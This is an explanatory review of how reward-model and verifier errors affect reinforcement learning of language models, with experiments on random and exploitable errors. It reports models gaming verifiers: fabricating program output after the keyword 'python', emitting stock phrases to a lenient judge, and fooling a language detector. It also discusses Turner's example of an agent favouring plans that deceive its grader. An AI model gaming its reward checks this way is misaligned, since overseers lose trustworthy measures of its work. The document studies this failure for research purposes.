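Training on the squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first few passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on ArmoRM itself. But with longer training, gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall.

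Across the six reward models, including the squeezed one, variance correlated at 0.83 with the early gain in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94. Six models are too few for precise estimates, and the squeezed model unusually combines perfect accuracy with low variance.

The effect depends on the optimiser. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so compressing the scores doesn't affect it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which should offset much of the compression, but it still learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. *EvoRS* (2026) tracks the percentage of such groups as a sign of a problem with the reward.

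### Where the variation comes from

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than its size. If $u$ is the true quality of an answer and $r$ its score, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid u)\big]$$

The first part comes from differences in average score between quality levels, and it helps training if better answers score higher. The second part comes from excessive sensitivity, meaning score differences between equally good answers. Raising specificity reduces this second part.

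Razin and colleagues' results support this distinction. One public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model they tested. It produced the largest increases in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, those increases did not lead to higher true rewards. *EvoRS* similarly warns that high variance is not enough evidence of a good reward if it comes only from noisy penalties.

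Sometimes developers can calculate how much of the variance is useful. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) considers a reward that requires both a correct answer and the right format. If correctness and format are independent, with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_f$, the share of the variance that reflects correctness is

$$\frac{1 - p_c}{1 - p_f \, p_c}$$

Suppose half the answers are correct. If only 20% have the right format, 56% of the variance reflects correctness. If 95% have the right format, the share rises to 95%.

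Combining several criteria can also reduce variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a variance of 0.10 for a weighted average of all criteria, compared with 0.18 for completeness alone and 0.16 for communication quality. An incomplete but clear answer can get the same average as a complete but confusing one. The paper argues that this weakens the learning signal, but averaging can also cancel noise, so lower variance alone doesn't show that useful information was lost.

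Missing a real difference can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which the push towards an answer equals its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a language model gives the best answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 30% of the time, and the rest are bad. These figures are invented:

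| Scores for best, mediocre and bad answers | Average reward | Push towards the best answer | Push towards the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 and 0 | 0.16 | +0.008 | +0.102 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0.01 | +0.010 | −0.003 |

With accurate scores, training pushes the model toward the mediocre answer about 12 times as strongly as toward the best one, and it can stall around the mediocre answer. Scoring the mediocre answer like a bad one removes this stronger push. Shang and colleagues also found in experiments that rewarding partly correct answers can hurt when a model is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

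The theory assumes that training takes every possible answer into account, but real training uses small samples. With eight answers per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups. In the other groups, the second set of scores gives every answer the same reward, so the language model learns nothing from them.

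## Which failure does more damage under the same optimiser

An invented example puts both failures into one score. Suppose an answer has a quality $q$ that people care about and a style $s$ that they don't. A language model can improve one only at the expense of the other, so that $q^2 + s^2 = 1$, and the score is

$$a q + b s$$

If $a$ is small, the score is excessively invariant to quality. If $b$ is above zero, it is excessively sensitive to style. An optimiser that finds the highest possible score reaches a quality of

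$$q = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

| Weight on quality, $a$ | Weight on style, $b$ | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The damage depends only on the ratio of the weights on quality and style. In the second row, the score hardly responds to quality, but style doesn't compete with quality, so a complete search still finds the best answer. Starting from the third row, cutting the weight on quality to a fifth does exactly as much damage as multiplying the weight on style by five. Real training can have worse results than those in the third row, as the falling accuracy in the hedging experiment showed.

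When people care about more than one quality, excessive invariance can do harm even if the score ignores style completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the optimiser may sacrifice the qualities that the score omits.

### Random errors

A complete search is unrealistic, so the comparison also needs evidence from training. Much of it comes from training language models on mathematics and programming with *verifiers*, which are programs or models that give an answer a reward of 1 if they accept it and 0 if they don't. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects.

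Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied verifiers that make these errors at random. If TPR is the share of right answers that a verifier accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Under GRPO, the average training weight of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training should therefore improve the model whenever $J$ is positive, and random errors should change only how fast it improves.

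This was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems for 1,410 steps, from a starting accuracy of about 12.8%. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

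The third and fourth rows have the same $J$, but false positives did more harm, which the formula may explain. If a model gets a problem right 13% of the time, a verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of its answers, and $\sigma$ is 0.19. A verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, and $\sigma$ is 0.44. Learning is therefore about 2.3 times as fast with the first verifier. Once the model is right more than half the time, learning is faster with false positives. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with errors eventually catch up.

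*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model also tolerated random errors well. The researchers gave each programming problem a 20% chance of having every test result reversed for every answer. The average reward on other problems stayed within one point of error-free training, although the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. A full reversal negates every training weight, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average weight is $1 - 2p$ times the correct one and keeps the right sign as long as $p$ is below 50%.

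### Errors that a model can learn

Real verifiers often repeat their errors. One that wrongly rejects a certain format will reject it every time, so a language model can learn to avoid that format. It can also learn to trigger a repeated false positive. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on these repeated errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. The table shows the percentage of 500 further questions that each trained model answered correctly. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

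| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | none |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | random error |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | random error |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | excessive sensitivity |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | excessive invariance |
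| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | both |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | both |

The last column is an interpretation, because Egashira and colleagues classify the errors only as false positives and false negatives. The keyword errors count as both failures because adding the keyword to a wrong answer raises its reward from 0 to 1 (excessive sensitivity), and with the keyword present, changing a right answer to a wrong one leaves the reward at 1 (excessive invariance).

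Rejecting a format mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the formula marker and then learned normally. But when the verifier rejected right answers *without* the marker, OLMo reached only 84.6% and did not fully recover in the time available.

A more extreme verifier rejected every answer in English. At first it rewarded almost no correct answers, but accuracy eventually rose. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. The experiment measures only arithmetic, so its results don't include the harm these changes would probably do to someone who asked a question in English.

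Accepting near misses caused a *plateau*, in which accuracy improves but stops well short of the level that error-free training reaches. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, and a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By around step 50, nearly every answer fell within the accepted range. All four answers to a question then received the same reward, which left almost nothing to learn from.

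Another verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse than with the symmetric tolerance, especially for OLMo. Aiming for the right answer is the safest strategy under a symmetric tolerance because that answer is in the middle of the accepted range. A one-sided tolerance puts it at the edge, so a model can make small errors less likely to be rejected by aiming too high or too low.

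"Certainly" also caused a plateau, but "python" caused *collapse*, in which accuracy falls during training. The models usually started with "Certainly" and then did the sum properly. When the keyword was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. In one example, the model answered the sum above with −33.054.

The two main models were base models, which had not learned to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python", so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which had only caused a plateau in the base models, made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except 0.01%. The researchers suggest that it could already produce nearly right answers, so the reward did little to improve it. Excessive invariance alone can therefore cause collapse too. OLMo3-32B, a much larger model, showed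 the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse as the main models.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why similar errors led to different results, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$, such as a keyword:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the weight that answer $y$ would get in training with an error-free verifier. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of $(1 + 1 - 1)/3$, or about 0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about −0.33.

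The researchers trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. These are four of them:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Final reward from an error-free verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

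Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau. They accompany good working, so training makes them more common even if they start out rare, and the verifier then rewards wrong answers that contain them. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model began repeating the instructions and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and the model learned not to use it.

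A trigger also has to work consistently. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, it greatly delayed learning but no longer caused complete collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit it.

These experiments make it hard to rank the two failures in general. Sensitivity to a format did little lasting harm to accuracy because the model could still earn the reward with correct answers, whereas sensitivity to "python" severely reduced accuracy because the model could earn the reward more easily with wrong ones. The verifier's initial error rate does not predict this difference well.

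### Occasional correct verification

A correct verifier may take too many resources to use at every step, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one occasionally. For errors that had caused a plateau, using it at one step in ten mostly turned the plateau into a delay. For "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required a correct verifier at every second step.

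In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned nothing from the steps that used it, as the Reward Blindness theorem would predict. They could still learn from the steps that used the correct verifier.

### Errors in real verifiers

The errors in real verifiers can be much less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. One version of the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests per task instead.

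The original tests accepted many programs that failed the extra tests. An audit found that about 48% of these programs were wrong, while most of the rest failed because of quirks in the tests. The original tests are excessively invariant, since a correct program can be changed into a wrong one and still pass. Even so, after 400 steps, the two versions' pass rates on new tasks differed by only 0.20 percentage points.

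False positives did not become more common during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and untrained models already wrote programs with the same faults. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing mistakes and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. The study used only small models, so a more capable one might still find a way to exploit the tests.

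Language models that act as verifiers are often easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and describe a judge that accepted a stock opening phrase as an answer. When a model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

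Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether a model can find and reproduce the error. That fits the controlled experiments well, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a language model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### The cost of rejecting right answers

Even when a model can learn to avoid a false negative, the lost rewards may matter. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based verifier had rejected. For 38.5% of them, two language models both marked the answer correct. The verifier had often rejected these answers because they contained words or used different formatting or notation. This is excessive sensitivity, because an equally correct answer gets a different reward.

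The verifier's errors waste training questions, because a question gives GRPO no training signal if all eight of its answers get a reward of 0. Early in training, the verifier marked all eight answers wrong for 50% of the questions, while a language model judge did so for only 35%.

To recover some of these answers, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to check only the answers that the rule-based verifier rejects. This added about 6% to the computation used in training. The table shows accuracy for two models trained with and without TinyV. HardVerify-Math is the researchers' own set of problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

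| Model | Test | Rule-based verifier | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | average of three other tests | 49.54% | 49.72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | average of three other tests | 55.34% | 56.94% |

For the first model, nearly all the improvement was on the problems that are hard to check. The researchers had chosen training questions known to produce false negatives, so the benefit on an ordinary set could be smaller. On the other hand, they marked the three other tests with the rule-based verifier, which may have rejected some right answers there too.

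### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. The categories depend on the language model as well as on the reward:

| Error | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | harmful, because training can lead to the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling score and is more likely than the best one | harmful, because training can stall around it |
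| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the model's initial average | benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the model almost never gives has the wrong score | benign |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score and is more likely than the best one | can be beneficial, because training avoids stalling around it |

Excessive invariance can belong to either category. Giving a mediocre answer and a bad one the same low score can speed up training, as in the previous section's example, but giving both the same middling score can slow it down. Both errors erase the same difference in quality, but only the second rewards the bad answer more than it should.

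The proofs also consider only a single prompt, and the result about mediocre answers assumes that changing one answer's probability doesn't directly change the probabilities of similar answers. In a real language model, learning a mediocre answer can help the model learn a better one that uses the same skills. In the researchers' extended analysis, such an answer doesn't necessarily prevent the model from reaching the best one.

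The classification suggests a different way to test reward models. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an error whenever the worse of two answers scores at least as high as the better one. *Harm-aware accuracy* ignores the error if the worse answer scores below the average of the language model's own answers. Suppose the better answer scores 0.2, the worse one 0.3, and the average is 0.5. The ranking is wrong, but training will push the model away from both answers, so harm-aware accuracy ignores the error.

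Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of human judgement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in the language model better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to unlikely answers did not consistently help, even though errors in such answers are benign according to the theory.

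### Weak selection and long training

A simple way to use a verifier is to sample answers until it accepts one. If a model is right with probability $c$, the accepted answer is right with probability

$$\frac{c \cdot \text{TPR}}{c \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - c) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose $c$ is 20%. If a verifier rejects half of the right answers and all the wrong ones, every answer it accepts is right, but getting one takes ten attempts on average instead of the five needed with a perfect verifier. If a verifier instead accepts all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, only 71% of the accepted answers are right. As Zhang notes, more computing power can't raise that percentage.

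Training can turn a rare false positive into a common one. In another invented example, 1% of a model's answers contain a keyword. These answers are always wrong, but the verifier always accepts them. The model's other answers are right 20% of the time in one case and 80% in the other, and the verifier judges them correctly. In each round, the model learns to imitate its accepted answers, as in success conditioning. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the model learns which kind of answer to give but doesn't get better at the task.

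| Rounds of training | Share with keyword, others 20% right | Share with keyword, others 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 56% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 86% | 2.4% |

One round does little harm in either case, but four rounds ruin the weaker model. A real model also gets better at the task during training, which reduces the keyword's advantage. The outcome then depends on whether the model learns the task or the keyword faster. This may be why rare phrases such as "let me verify" never became common.

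Longer training makes many false negatives less harmful, because the model has time to learn a format the verifier accepts and catch up. A short test of a verifier can therefore overstate the harm from avoidable false negatives and understate the harm from exploitable false positives. In Gupta and Joshi's cases, rewards and true performance began to diverge at about step 250 with one verifier and step 450 with another.

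The length of training also matters for errors in rare answers, which Shang and colleagues call benign. Their guarantee covers only answers whose initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An answer above the limit can still be harmless.

### Does a learned concept have to withstand optimisation?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that developers should avoid designs that need a learned concept to withstand unlimited optimisation. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". A *grader* here is anything that scores an AI system's plans, and it is robust if it has no errors that a strong search could exploit.

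Turner's example is an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person *thinks* a plan will produce. A plan that deceives the person is just as good to this agent as one that produces diamonds, and may be easier to carry out.

Searching through more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The grader will overrate the highest-scoring of 10 plans by about 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2. This effect is called the *optimiser's curse*. The errors could be much larger for plans unlike anything the grader has learned from.

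Turner would rather train an agent to care about diamonds themselves. Such an agent may still misjudge its plans, but it has no reason to look for plans that fool it, because being fooled produces no diamonds. If it knows it judges badly in certain situations, it can avoid them, as a recovering gambler might stay away from casinos.

One reply is that an agent can also learn the wrong values, and may then compete with people for resources. Neither a perfect grader nor training that instils exactly the intended values is realistic, so the case for Turner's approach depends on which kind of imperfection does less damage. Supporters can answer that slightly wrong values may be tolerable, while an agent that wants only high grades will search for the grader's worst errors.

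Another reply is that the argument is strongest when a simple, fixed grader must score an enormous number of possible plans. A grader that developers keep updating, and that also marks down suspicious plans, would be harder to fool. But a capable agent optimising for high grades would still have a reason to look for whatever errors remain.

Turner's approach also needs a source of reward during training, but that reward only has to be right about the situations that come up in training, which is a much weaker requirement than being right about every possible plan. The experiments by Egashira and colleagues show that even this requirement can be hard to meet. Training reinforced a keyword until their models stopped doing the sums, and this didn't require the models to want high grades or plan a deception. But the instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" was unharmed, which supports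 the view that an error does no damage if training never encounters it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave et al., 2023) is also pessimistic about robust graders. Even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Robustness may therefore continue to lag behind capability, although safety researchers have often assumed that more capable AI systems will be harder to fool.

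Most alignment proposals rely on *helper systems*, such as reward models, to align the main AI system. Gleave and colleagues expect many of these proposals to fail because the helpers will be exploitable. Their concern is broader than Turner's because it also applies to helpers that only supply rewards during training. If they are right, developers need either more robust helpers or methods that still work when a helper is exploitable.

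An exploitable helper doesn't always cause a failure, as the original MBPP tests show. Developers can also stop training early or penalise large changes in the model, although both limit how much it can improve. But Gupta and Joshi point out that a model can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the trigger, so a verifier that was safe for one model may fail with a more capable one.
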